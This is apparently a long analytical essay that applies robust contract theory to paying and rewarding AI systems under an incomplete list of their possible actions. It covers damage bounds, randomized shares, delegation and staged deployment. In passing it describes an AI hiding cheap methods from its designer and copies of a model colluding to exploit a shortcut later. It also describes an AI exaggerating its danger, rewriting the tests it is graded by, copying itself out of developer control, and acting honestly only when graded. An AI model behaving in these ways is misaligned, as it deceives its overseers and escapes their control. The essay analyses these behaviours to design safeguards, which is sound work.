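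These results have limits. The attack on HAWK cut the estimated number of steps needed to break its smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, but the larger versions remained impractical to attack, and the full AES cipher has not been broken. No product was using HAWK, and its designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, takes this as a sign that public evaluation worked. Designers of AI oversight could copy that process by publishing which actions they have ruled out and why, and inviting others, including AI systems, to prove them wrong.

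Sometimes a designer rules out an action because theory suggests that no computer could carry it out in a reasonable time. For example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle in which many variables must be set to true or false to satisfy a long list of short conditions. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Both companies published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

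Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that one computer scientist, Daniel Lokshtanov, thought about 50 of his own papers might need another look. If a designer rules out ten actions separately but relies on the same conjecture each time, all ten judgements can fail together. It helps to note next to each entry which conjecture it rests on and who doubts that conjecture. Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years.

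Refuting a conjecture about difficulty doesn't make every difficult action feasible. The Standard quotes Williams calling the result still theoretical. Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?* reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, told the same news agency that the result does not threaten computer security, though later work might make stronger encryption necessary. Similarly, a month later, Anthropic published new methods for attacking the mathematics behind two encryption standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes that reviewers found the proposed attack needed more computation than known attacks. The work weakened the assumption behind the standards but didn't give anyone a practical way to break them.

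These cases can't be used to estimate the probability that a given list is incomplete, because they are successes that companies chose to announce, and nobody has counted the actions that were judged infeasible and remained so over the same period. They suggest that difficulty alone is a weak reason for leaving an action out, especially when the mechanism will stay in place while models improve. Safer reasons are that the AI lacks access to something the action requires, or that the action has been proved impossible under assumptions that hold for the real system.

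None of these cases shows that an AI would choose a harmful action. Anthropic's researchers asked for the attacks on HAWK and AES, and with AES they had to push the model to keep trying. The 2026 results are evidence that such an action may be available. They are not evidence that an AI would gain anything from it, but they are relevant to how much effort it would take. When an attack that once took experts years takes only days, a motive that was too weak to matter before may become strong enough.

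## Tie the AI's payoff to the principal's

In the running example, a 20% share of output guarantees the principal 64 because the principal always keeps four times what the agent receives. Carroll built on this observation to prove that if the agent may have actions nobody has listed, no contract fixed in advance guarantees the principal more than the best share does.

As in the added-action test, an action in his model consists only of a cost and a probability for each level of output, and the principal judges each contract by the payoff it guarantees across every action set that contains the known actions. The proof also assumes limited liability, costs that are never negative, and at least one known action that produces more on average than it costs. Both sides care only about average payoffs, not risk.

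If the principal pays an AI with a promise, the AI's share could be a donation proportional to the value of its work.

### What a share guarantees

Suppose the contract pays the agent a fraction *a* of output. As before, let *V* be the agent's best payoff from the known actions. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The agent can always take its best known action, so whatever it chooses must give it at least *V*.
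2. Costs are never negative, so the expected payment must also be at least *V*.
3. For every 1 that the agent receives, the principal keeps (1 − *a*)/*a*. The principal's expected payoff is therefore at least (1 − *a*)/*a* times *V*.

With a 20% share, *V* is 16 and (1 − *a*)/*a* is 4, which gives 64. The principal can't count on more, because the agent would switch to a free action that produced just over 80. Carroll notes that the economist Sylvain Chassang had published the same bound in 2013. Carroll added the proof that no other contract guarantees more.

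To find the best share, suppose the known work produces *Y* on average and costs *c*. Then *V* is *aY* − *c*, and the guarantee is

(1 − *a*)(*Y* − *c*/*a*) = *Y* + *c* − (*aY* + *c*/*a*).

The term *aY* is what the principal pays for the known work, and it shrinks with the share. The term *c*/*a* grows as the share shrinks, because an agent that earns little from working will leave for almost anything. The two terms multiply to *cY* whatever the share is, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That gives

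*a* = √(*c*/*Y*), with a guarantee of (√*Y* − √*c*)².

In the running example, the best share is √(4/100), or 20%, and the guarantee is (10 − 2)², or 64.

| Share | Principal's payoff if the list is complete | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 54 |
| 20% | 80 | 64 |
| 30% | 70 | 60.67 |
| 50% | 50 | 46 |

A designer who trusted the list would offer 4%, which guarantees nothing, so a linear contract isn't necessarily robust. Carroll warns economists not to cite his theorem in models that assume the list is complete and allow only linear contracts for convenience, because the best share in those models is generally different.

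Small errors in the share do little harm. If work costs 6, the best share is about 24% and guarantees 57, while the 20% share still guarantees 56. Expecting a guarantee of 64 would be the designer's more serious mistake.

When the designer knows several productive actions, the best guarantee comes from the one with the largest √*Y* − √*c*, which may not be the most valuable one. Suppose the agent can also produce 150 at a cost of 20. If the list of actions were complete, the principal would pay 20 for an output of 150 and keep 130. But a share aimed at that action guarantees only about 60, so the designer should stay with the 20% share and the lower-cost work. Low-cost known actions help because an agent that gains a lot from them is hard to tempt into doing something else.

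This also gives an AI a reason to hide low-cost methods. Suppose the designer knows only a way of producing 100 that costs 30. The best share to give the AI is then about 55%, which guarantees the designer about 20. An AI that can secretly do the same work for 4 would take home about 51, compared with 16 if the designer knew. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) studies an agent that chooses which actions to disclose to a principal who assumes the list is complete. Carroll's principal knows the list may be incomplete and still gets the guaranteed 20, but overpays. It therefore seems unwise to rely on the AI's account of what its work costs.

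### Why no other contract guarantees more

The proof replaces any contract with a share that guarantees at least as much. For example, in the noisy version of the running example, work produces 50 or 150 with equal chances, and the contract pays 20 if output reaches 100. An agent that works expects a payment of 10 and has a cost of 4, so *V* is 6.

Picture a graph with output on the horizontal axis and payment on the vertical axis.

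1. **Find the worst point.** Plot each possible action at its expected output and expected payment. Since an action can mix output levels in any proportions, these points fill the whole region spanned by the contract's curve (its convex hull). The agent rejects every point below the height *V*. Of the points that remain, the worst for the principal is normally the one where the horizontal line at *V* meets the region's left edge. In the example, this is a free action that reaches 100 with a probability of 30% and otherwise produces nothing. It gives the agent 6 and the principal 24.

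2. **Draw the supporting line.** This is a straight line that touches the region at the worst point and has none of the region above it. Here it runs from the origin through an output of 100 and a payment of 20, so it represents a 20% share. The contract never pays more than the line, so the principal always keeps at least four times the payment. Four times 6 is 24, so this one inequality accounts for the entire guarantee.

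3. **Use the line as the contract.** The line pays at least as much as the old contract at every output, so the agent's best known payoff can't fall. In the example it rises from 6 to 16, because the agent now also earns something when output is 50. The principal still keeps four times the payment, so the guarantee rises from 24 to 64.

4. **Remove any fixed payment.** In other cases the line may start above zero, which means that the agent gets something even when it produces nothing. Dropping that amount doesn't change which action the agent prefers, and it saves the principal money.

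What remains is a share. (Contracts that guarantee nothing need no such treatment, because some share always guarantees a positive amount.) The general form of the inequality in step 2 is

*y* − *w*(*y*) ≥ *k* + *m* · *w*(*y*) for every output *y*,

where *k* and *m* are fixed numbers that describe the line, and the contract's guarantee is *k* + *mV*. So even a complicated contract gets its guarantee from a linear link between the two payoffs. The principal knows almost nothing about what the agent will do except that it will end up with at least *V*, and such a link is the only way to turn that knowledge into a minimum for the principal.

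Other contracts can do as well as the best share. The bonus of 20 for reaching 100 does so when work always produces exactly 100. Carroll shows that only a share is optimal if every known action, apart from doing nothing, has some chance of producing any level of output.

Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, credits a shorter proof to Lucas Maestri. It uses the share of output that pays the agent the same average amount for the known work as the old contract did. In the noisy example, the old contract pays an average of 10 for work that produces an average of 100, so the share is 10%. The agent might also have a free action that has the same results as work 60% of the time and otherwise produces nothing. Under the old contract, this action pays the agent 6, as much as working does after costs, and leaves the principal with 54. The old contract therefore can't guarantee the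 principal more than 54, which is what a 10% share guarantees. This proof is easier to check by hand, but Carroll prefers the supporting line because it extends more readily to other models.

### What the theorem depends on

The theorem holds only if the principal considers a wide range of actions possible. If the list were complete, the best contract would often pay only for the output that most strongly indicates the intended action. Even partial knowledge of what the agent *cannot* do may make a bonus better than a share. Suppose the designer can rule out any unlisted action that reaches 100 more than half the time. A bonus of just over 8 for reaching 100 then keeps the agent working and guarantees the principal almost 92. No share guarantees more than 64, because a free action that produces just over 80 is still possible. The proof fails at step 1 because the designer has ruled out the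 worst point, a free action that succeeds slightly more than half the time.

Knowing the limits of an AI's abilities can thus be worth more than choosing the right form of contract. But the events of 2026 give reason to doubt that designers know those limits, and a designer who offers the bonus of 8 and is wrong about them can be sure of only about 46.

Limited liability also matters, since a principal who could sell the project outright would be sure of 96. If the agent has something to lose but can't afford the whole project, the principal can demand a deposit. A deposit of 16 with a 20% share for the agent raises the guarantee from 64 to 80, and a deposit of 46 with a 50% share raises it to 92. Carroll's theorem still applies, with the lowest possible payment set below zero. The best contract is then a share plus that lowest payment, and the share has to rise if the agent would otherwise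 refuse the deal. A developer could therefore improve the guarantee by finding something that the AI values and would forfeit, though few current proposals seem to include this.

Carroll proves that the principal can't improve on the conservative share's guarantee by letting the AI choose from a menu of contracts, even though its choice could reveal what it can do. Suppose an agent with only the known actions would pick the 20% share from the menu. An agent that can also produce 81 for free would get 16.20 under that share, leaving the principal 64.80. It would pick another contract only if it expected at least 16.20, and because the free action produces only 81 in total, the principal would get at most 64.80. In general, any action that damages the principal under the share does at least as much damage when the agent has a choice.

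Additional measurements can help, though. Carroll considers a principal who observes quantities besides output, such as the computing time an AI used, and can infer from them a minimum cost for the action taken. Under the best contract, the principal then pays a fixed rate for output and a fixed rate, positive or negative, for each of the other quantities.

Dütting and colleagues describe a result showing that linear contracts are also the best protection for a principal who knows the full list of actions, with the cost and average output of each, but not how the results vary around those averages. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, extends this to an agent that divides its effort among several tasks. Zuo also finds that in a team, if even one agent's contract isn't a fixed amount plus a share, the only robust equilibrium is that nobody makes an effort. These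 results help a designer who has misjudged how much an action's effects vary, but not one who has misjudged the average.

### Drawing the share at random

Carroll's theorem covers contracts that the principal fixes in advance, and he left open whether a principal could do better by choosing at random. Kambhampati (2022) proved in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that a principal can. Whenever the best fixed share is above zero, tossing a coin between that share and a slightly smaller one guarantees the principal more than any fixed contract. The agent sees which share it has been given before it acts.

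Suppose the principal tosses a coin between paying the agent a 20% share and an 11% share. The most harmful unlisted action is a free one that produces just over 80 under the 20% share, or about 64 under the 11% share alone. But an agent that has both actions will always take the one that produces more, since both are free and its payment rises with output. So an agent that has the most harmful action for the 20% share also produces 80 under the 11% share, where the principal keeps 89% of it. The principal's average payoff is then 67.60, instead of 64 with a fixed 20% share. If the list of actions is complete, the average is 84.50 instead of 80.

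The lower share can't be too small. If it were 5%, an agent that drew it would switch from work to a free action producing just over 20, and the guarantee would fall below 50.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, worked out the best lottery. They first show that the principal never needs to include anything but shares in it. The best lottery draws from all the shares between zero and some top share *t*, and gives each share *a* a weight proportional to 1/(1 − *a*), so higher shares are somewhat more likely. Its guarantee is

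*V*(*t*) / (−ln(1 − *t*)),

where *V*(*t*) is the agent's best payoff from the known actions under the top share and ln is the natural logarithm. The principal chooses *t* to make this as large as possible.

This works because the principal keeps a fraction 1 − *a* of output, and the weight of 1/(1 − *a*) cancels that fraction. The principal's expected payoff is therefore the output under each share, added up over all shares from zero to *t* and divided by −ln(1 − *t*). If the share rises by a small step, the agent's best payoff rises by that step times the agent's output. So when the agent can idle for free, the sum of output over all shares equals the agent's payoff under the top share, which is at least *V*(*t*). The lottery thus ties the principal's expected payoff to the agent's, as a fixed share does, but at a better rate.

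In the running example, the best top share is about 26.9% and the guarantee is about 73.1. The principal also gets 73.1 if the list is complete, less than the 80 from a fixed 20% share. About 13% of draws produce a share below 4%, at which an agent with only the known actions would idle. A designer who is fairly confident in the list might prefer the coin toss, which guarantees less than the best lottery but is better than the fixed share in both situations.

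The gain from a lottery can be far larger when the work costs the agent almost as much as it produces. If producing 100 cost 81, the best fixed share would be 90% and would guarantee the principal 1, while the best lottery would guarantee about 4.7. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two guarantees has no upper limit, but both guarantees become tiny as it grows.

The lottery's guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the agent has to learn its share before it acts. If it knew only the odds, it would respond as though it had been offered the average share, about 14% in the best lottery, and the guarantee would drop to about 62. Second, the actions available to the agent must not depend on the draw. Kambhampati points out that if the worst set of actions could arise after the draw, the principal could guarantee no more than with the best fixed share. For an AI, this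 second condition seems reasonable when training and tools determine what it can do before the developer draws a share. It wouldn't hold if an attacker could see the result and then give the AI a new tool.

Kambhampati and colleagues add that the principal needs no outside party to enforce the result of the draw, because every share in the lottery earns the principal the same amount against the worst set of actions. This may not help much in practice, because a developer who believes the list is complete and draws a share of 3% would want to draw again, which would change the odds on which the guarantee depends.

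### When the AI delegates to other AIs

Carroll's model has a single agent, but developers often have one AI assign work to others. *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* (Walton and Carroll, 2022) replaces the agent with a counterparty that can have any internal structure. The model specifies only which output distributions the principal thinks each contract might produce. The paper gives two conditions under which paying a share of output is still the best contract.

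The first condition is called richness. If the principal thinks a result is possible, then any other result with the same expected output and a higher expected payment must be possible too. In other words, the counterparty may always find a way to extract more money for the same output.

The other condition, responsiveness, limits how the counterparty may react when the contract changes. Suppose a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for everything the counterparty might have done under the old contract, and no more for some result it would not have chosen. The counterparty must not switch to that result. A single agent that maximises its expected payoff always meets this condition. One could test an AI system by changing its rewards in this way and checking whether it switches to such a result.

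If both conditions hold, the designer can again replace any contract with a share, this time by drawing a line from the origin through the contract's worst point. The line rewards low output less and high output more than the old contract did, so a responsive counterparty has no reason to produce less than it did at the worst point.

Walton and Carroll apply this to a principal who hires a supervisor, who in turn writes a contract for a worker. The result depends on what the supervisor knows:

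- If the supervisor knows everything the worker can do, a share is the best contract for the principal to offer.
- If the supervisor may know more than the principal but suspects that the worker has further actions, and plans for the worst case, a share is again best.
- If the supervisor knows no more than the principal does and also plans for the worst case, responsiveness fails and some other contract may be better.

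The last case could easily arise with AI systems, for example when a developer gives a coordinating AI the same documentation of its subordinates that the developer has. It is also hard to spot if you treat the supervisor and the worker as one agent. Walton and Carroll show that this shortcut doesn't preserve the principal's uncertainty, even when the supervisor knows everything and a share is best.

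They also prove a partial converse. Leaving aside contracts that would never be optimal, if responsiveness fails, the principal could value the possible results in a way that makes a nonlinear contract better than every share. Responsiveness is therefore nearly necessary as well as sufficient.

### Learning from what the AI does

A developer usually deploys an AI more than once and can learn from earlier deployments. Liu models this with two agents who work for the same principal, one after the other. The principal sees which action the first agent took and then writes a new contract for the second. Liu considers three ways the two agents' sets of actions could be related, because the relation determines what the principal can learn.

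If the two sets are unrelated, the principal learns nothing about the second agent from the first agent's behaviour and should offer the usual best share both times. In the running example, this guarantees 64 each time, or 128 in total.

The second agent may instead be able to do everything the first could and possibly more, as one would hope of an updated model. The principal can then add the observed action to the known ones and recalculate the share. Suppose the first agent abandons work for a free action that produces 81. This is close to the worst that can happen in the first period, but the principal now knows of a free way to produce 81 and can guarantee almost that amount in the second period with a tiny share. Because the most damaging action in the first period also gives the principal the most useful information for the second, the worst case over both periods is milder than twice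 the worst case of one. With a 20% share in the first period and equal weight on each period, the total guarantee rises from 128 to about 136.

The third possibility is that both agents have the same actions, as two copies of one model with the same tools might. The principal then also learns what the first agent could not do, since it would have taken any action that paid it more. Suppose the principal offers the small bonus of 4.01 and the first agent works. No available action can give an agent more than 0.01 under that bonus, so the principal can offer it again and be sure of 95.99. The contract that was fragile is now safe, at least for agents with the same actions. The best second contract may therefore be nonlinear if the first one was. But a principal who plans both periods from the start still can't do better than to start with a share, because the bonus might have failed the first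 time.

Linear contracts can also fall short when the agent has to search over time. Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025), in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*, study an agent that searches through projects one at a time for a principal who knows only one of them. The best contracts in their model resemble debt because the agent earns nothing unless the result exceeds a threshold. Such a contract preserves the value of continuing to search, so a developer who wants an AI to look through many candidate designs shouldn't assume that paying it a fixed share of the result's value is best.

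Liu's results rest on two assumptions that are hard to meet with AI. One is that the principal observes the first agent's action, including its cost and the probabilities of its results, and not only the output. Liu concedes that this is a strong assumption but suggests it might hold if the agent repeats the action many times under the same contract. The other is that each agent cares only about its own payoff, but two copies of a model may share an aim that extends beyond one job. The first copy could then pass up a profitable shortcut so that the principal wrongly rules it out. Once the principal has gone back to the small bonus, the second copy could use the shortcut.

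## Find how much damage the guarantee survives

In the running example, a 20% share guarantees the principal 64 only if the worst an agent can do is produce nothing. The Alignment Project objects that this assumption excludes harmful actions such as corporate sabotage, which nobody should rule out for an AI. For example, an AI with access to a company's systems might delete its data. The standard model makes the same assumption. In the version Dütting and colleagues present, every outcome is worth at least zero to the principal.

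The objection is right about the size of the guarantee, but the theorem still holds as long as the damage has some limit. Carroll notes that setting the lowest output at zero is only a choice of scale. If output can fall to −300, the designer can add 300 to every output, apply the theorem and subtract 300 at the end. The best fixed contract is still a share, but it is a share of the amount by which output exceeds its lowest possible level. The agent gets nothing if it causes the maximum damage, and it gets something for leaving things as they are.

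Carroll handles private benefits in a similar way. If an action could be worth up to 12 to the agent apart from any payment, the designer adds 12 to the cost of every action. No cost is then negative, so the theorem applies again.

### A formula for damage and private benefits

Let *Y* be the average output of the known work and *c* its cost, as before. Let *L* be the damage bound, the largest loss that any action could cause, and let *B* be the largest private benefit. Carroll doesn't combine his two remarks. Worked out here from his assumptions, the combined guarantee is

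(√(*Y* + *L*) − √(*c* + *B*))² − *L*.

This is the earlier guarantee, (√*Y* − √*c*)², with *L* added to the output, *B* added to the cost, and *L* subtracted from the result to return to the original scale. The best share is √((*c* + *B*)/(*Y* + *L*)), and the formula holds as long as *Y* + *L* is greater than *c* + *B*.

Suppose damage can reach 300 and there are no private benefits. The best contract pays the agent 10% of the amount by which output exceeds −300, so it gets 40 for working, or 36 after its costs, and 30 for doing nothing. It will abandon work only for an action that pays at least 36, which requires an average output of at least 60. The principal then keeps at least 24 after paying the agent.

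| Largest possible damage | Best share | Pay for working | Pay for doing nothing | Guarantee | Guarantee if the designer keeps the old 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 44 | 16.7% | 24 | 7.33 | 56 | 37.60 |
| 300 | 10% | 40 | 30 | 24 | −116 |
| 576 | 7.7% | 52 | 44.31 | 0 | −281.60 |

*The running example with no private benefits. The old share pays 20% of positive output and nothing below zero.*

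The old share does badly because the agent loses no more by destroying 300 than by producing nothing. The worst unlisted action is a gamble that takes the agent no effort. Just over 40% of the time it produces 200, the most the example allows, and otherwise it does as much damage as possible. The agent gets slightly more from the gamble than from working, and the principal bears the losses.

Overestimating the damage is safer than underestimating it. A designer who plans for 300 when the real limit is 44 has a guarantee of 24 instead of 56, but one who plans for 44 when the real limit is 300 could lose about 74.

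With the right contract, the guarantee falls slowly as the possible damage grows. Each extra unit of possible damage lowers the guarantee by the share the agent receives, because the principal has to pay that share on one more unit. A modest payment is enough to discourage damage because the agent gains nothing from causing it. But the contract also pays an AI more if the designer thinks it is dangerous. Raising the estimated damage from 0 to 300 doubles the pay for the same work, so an AI could profit by exaggerating the harm it could do.

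Private benefits harm the guarantee much more than possible damage does. If an unlisted action could be worth up to 12 to the agent and no damage is possible, the guarantee falls from 64 to 36, even after the designer raises the share to 40%. (If the share stays at 20%, the guarantee falls to 16.) Without private benefits, possible damage would have to reach 189 to lower the guarantee to 36.

The two problems also make each other worse. The guarantee reaches zero when the possible damage equals

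(*Y* − *c* − *B*)² / (4(*c* + *B*)).

In the running example, the guarantee survives damage of up to 576 without private benefits, but only 110.25 with a private benefit of 12. It also survives more damage when the known work costs less. If that work cost 1 instead of 4 and there were no private benefits, the guarantee would survive damage of about 2,450.

Carroll warns that his model is unsuitable when private benefits could be very large, such as when an agent might steal all the output. The known work in the running example creates a surplus of 96, so if an agent could steal something worth 100 to it, no contract would guarantee the principal anything. This seems to be a serious limit on paying AIs with promises. An AI that wanted to copy itself to a computer outside the developer's control might value that far more than any donation the developer would offer.

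### Limiting the stakes and staging deployment

The Alignment Project asks how to trade a lower probability of harm against a less useful model. The formula applies to a related tradeoff, in which the designer limits the size of the harm rather than its probability. Suppose an AI that maintains software could do damage of 300, and the guarantee is therefore 24. Backups and read-only access to customer records would cut the possible damage to 44 but make the AI less useful. These restrictions raise the guarantee as long as the work is still worth more than about 61, so the developer could give up as much as 39% of the work's value.

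Shrinking the whole job leaves a negative guarantee negative. If the output, cost, damage and private benefit all fall to a tenth, so does the guarantee. A small pilot still limits the total loss, which matters to a developer who could not survive a larger one. But to make the guarantee positive, a restriction has to cut damage or private benefits by a larger proportion than it cuts the value of the work. Backups probably do this, and so do spending limits set just above what the task needs.

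*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and government agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, already recommends deploying such systems incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks" (quoted by ASIS International). The formula could serve as a test for moving to the next stage. If wider access raises the possible damage from 44 to 300, the value of the work would have to rise from 100 to about 135 to keep the guarantee at 56.

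Good behaviour at an early stage is weak evidence about private benefits that appear only with wider access. An AI that can't reach the company's bank account can't steal from it, so its record doesn't show what it would do if it had the password. If the next stage raises the possible damage from 44 to about 110 and also introduces a private benefit of 12, the guarantee falls from 56 to zero. A developer should therefore re-estimate both the damage and the private benefit before each expansion, and not treat a clean record as evidence that they are still low.

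### Making the agent bear the loss

All these figures assume limited liability. Dütting and colleagues say economists impose it partly to exclude trivial but unrealistic solutions. Selling the project to the agent for 96, for example, would also protect the principal from any damage, because the agent would own whatever it destroyed. But an AI would need 300 on top of the price to cover the worst damage.

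A deposit of 16 with a 20% share requires less money and guarantees the principal 80 when no damage is possible. The guarantee still holds when damage is possible if the agent also owes 20% of any damage it causes. If damage can reach 300, the agent then needs 76 instead of 16. The company that supplies the AI could put up the money, but then the company would have the incentive, and the AI would behave differently only if the company trained or controlled it accordingly.

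### When the reward costs nothing

A training reward removes the main obstacle in these examples, because the developer gives up nothing by increasing it. Bergemann and colleagues also put no upper limit on the reward, so a developer could in principle make it as large as necessary.

Suppose the AI chooses the action *a* that maximises *k* · *v*(*a*) + *b*(*a*). Here *v*(*a*) is the principal's expected payoff, *k* is the weight of the reward, and *b*(*a*) is the AI's private benefit minus its effort. Suppose also that *b* differs by at most *B* between any two actions, listed or not. Then any action that the AI prefers to a known action *a*₀ costs the principal at most *B*/*k*. This bound, also worked out here from the stated assumptions, takes two lines to prove:

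1. Because the AI prefers *a*, *k* · *v*(*a*) + *b*(*a*) ≥ *k* · *v*(*a*₀) + *b*(*a*₀).
2. Rearranging gives *v*(*a*) ≥ *v*(*a*₀) − (*b*(*a*) − *b*(*a*₀))/*k* ≥ *v*(*a*₀) − *B*/*k*.

Neither the action set nor the damage bound appears in the result. In the running example, an unlisted action might give the AI a private benefit of 12 and save it the 4 that work costs, so *B* is now 16. If *k* is 1, the principal is guaranteed 84, compared with 36 under the best share. If *k* is 1,600, the principal is guaranteed 99.99, even if the AI could cause damage of 576 or much more. The AI could still cause that damage, but it would lose far more reward than it could privately gain.

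Bergemann and colleagues use similar reasoning when several AIs report on themselves. The designer scores each AI on how well its report predicts the others' reports. Lying lowers the expected score, so the designer can multiply the score by a number large enough that the loss outweighs anything the AI could gain by lying. In their model, this gain has an upper limit because the lists of possible actions and circumstances are finite, but a designer whose list is incomplete has to assume a limit.

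Free rewards also reduce the harm from small lapses by the agent. With ordinary payments, the result that Bacchiocchi and colleagues proved allows a lapse of 0.01 to reduce the principal's payoff by up to 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a free reward, a lapse of δ adds only δ/*k* to the possible loss. A larger reward therefore helps only if the lapse doesn't grow with it. It doesn't help, for example, if the AI ignores any difference smaller than 1% of the reward at stake.

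### What the scaled reward requires

The bound assumes that the reward measures the principal's payoff accurately for every action the AI might take, including those nobody listed. If the measurement is wrong, a larger *k* makes the AI pursue the wrong thing more strongly.

Private benefits must also have a limit, though this limit can be much higher than when the principal rewards the AI with promises. If an action could be worth a million to the AI, the principal still loses at most 1 when *k* is a million. No value of *k* is large enough for an AI that would give up any amount of reward to achieve some other aim.

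The developer also cannot choose *k*, which describes how heavily the trained AI weighs reward against its other goals. Many training methods rescale rewards before using them, so multiplying every reward by 1,000 may produce the same model. The developer would have to estimate *k* from the AI's behaviour.

The AI must also keep caring about the reward after it is deployed, when there may be no reward to collect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and the developer preferred the opposite, while the other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour showed which preference the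 model followed.

The researchers applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. As training went on, the model generally became more likely to follow the grader, while its tendency to follow other authorities changed less. In another test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. Its belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty affected its honesty far more in the late version than in the early one.

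This is some evidence that training can make a model care about reward, as the bound requires. But Højmark and colleagues warn that even with a perfect grader, such a model could misbehave where grading is absent or has no power over it. If the AI thinks its action will be graded with probability *q*, the reward counts for only *qk*, and the bound becomes *B*/(*qk*). In the example where *k* is 1,600, a one-in-a-thousand chance of grading raises the possible loss from 0.01 to 10. If the AI is sure that nobody will grade its action, there is no bound.

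A reward can also become less effective if the AI's task can end early. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* that this brings limited liability back. They describe an AI assistant whose user will leave if their total satisfaction falls to zero. Satisfaction is at 10, and the AI has one reply left. Because nothing after the user leaves counts for the AI, it treats any loss greater than 10 as a loss of 10.

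| Reply | Possible changes in satisfaction | True average | Average as the AI counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The AI gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user on average. It would choose the moderate answer if satisfaction were above 50, because it would then count more of the possible loss. Raising the penalty for the worst result from 100 to 10,000 doesn't change its choice, since it still counts the penalty as 10. But raising the reward for asking from 1 to more than 9 makes the AI ask, which carries no risk of the worst result. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding safe alternatives, because larger penalties have no effect once the AI can lose no more.

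## Check that the rewarded measure tracks the real outcome

A contract on output doesn't need to list the agent's possible actions, but the principal can pay only for output as measured. A share of output, like the scaled reward, therefore protects the principal only if output is measured correctly even when the agent takes an action nobody foresaw.

Suppose the AI maintains software, and the developer values its work by the automated tests that the software passes. The known work still costs the AI 4 and produces 100, both measured and real. Now add a free action in which the AI rewrites the tests. Under the 20% share, the payoffs are:

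| Action | Measured output | Real output | AI's payoff | Developer's measured payoff | Developer's real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 100 | 100 | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| Rewrite the tests | 150 | 0 | 30 | 120 | −30 |

The AI rewrites the tests. Carroll's theorem still holds, because the measured payoff of 120 is above the guaranteed 64. But the AI's share depends only on the measured payoff, so the theorem doesn't limit the real loss.

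To guarantee a real payoff, the designer needs a limit on how far any action can push the measure above the real value. If that limit is *G*, the share guarantees a real payoff of at least 64 − *G*. With the scaled reward of the last section, the possible loss rises from *B*/*k* to *B*/*k* + *G*, and increasing *k* does not reduce *G*. So the designer still has to know how far each action could inflate the measure.

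### A measure that leaves something out

A measure can also be accurate about everything it covers but leave out something the principal values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when an AI keeps increasing such a measure in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

In the model, the world has *L* features that a human values. More of any feature is better, but the features share resources, so past some point the AI can raise one only by lowering another. The human gives the AI a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* features, and the AI gradually moves the world towards the highest proxy value it can reach. The model has no list of actions, and the AI may take any feasible path. The designer would instead have to list everything that matters about the result.

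In one example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose that diversity and well-being start high and no feature can fall below zero.

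| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout the optimization, while true utility rises and then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level.

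Here the loss is small because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The main theorem gives the conditions under which continued optimisation drives utility arbitrarily low, whichever incomplete proxy the human chose. First, at least one left-out feature must be able to fall far enough. Second, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, the second condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

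Under some technical assumptions, the second condition holds if, for example, each feature adds less and less utility per unit of resources as it grows. Suppose a measured feature *m* and an unmeasured feature *q* must add up to zero, and utility is −2⁻ᵐ − 2⁻ᑫ. Utility is −2 when both features are zero, about −32 when *m* is 5 and about −1,024 when *m* is 10. If utility were *m* + *q*, the condition would fail, because the AI could keep trading one feature for the other without changing utility.

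Among the feasible states that reach a given level of utility, one has the highest proxy value. If the AI can still lower a feature the proxy leaves out, it can use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. The highest proxy values therefore all lie in states with lower utility, and an AI that keeps optimising ends up there. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile and the measurement is accurate.

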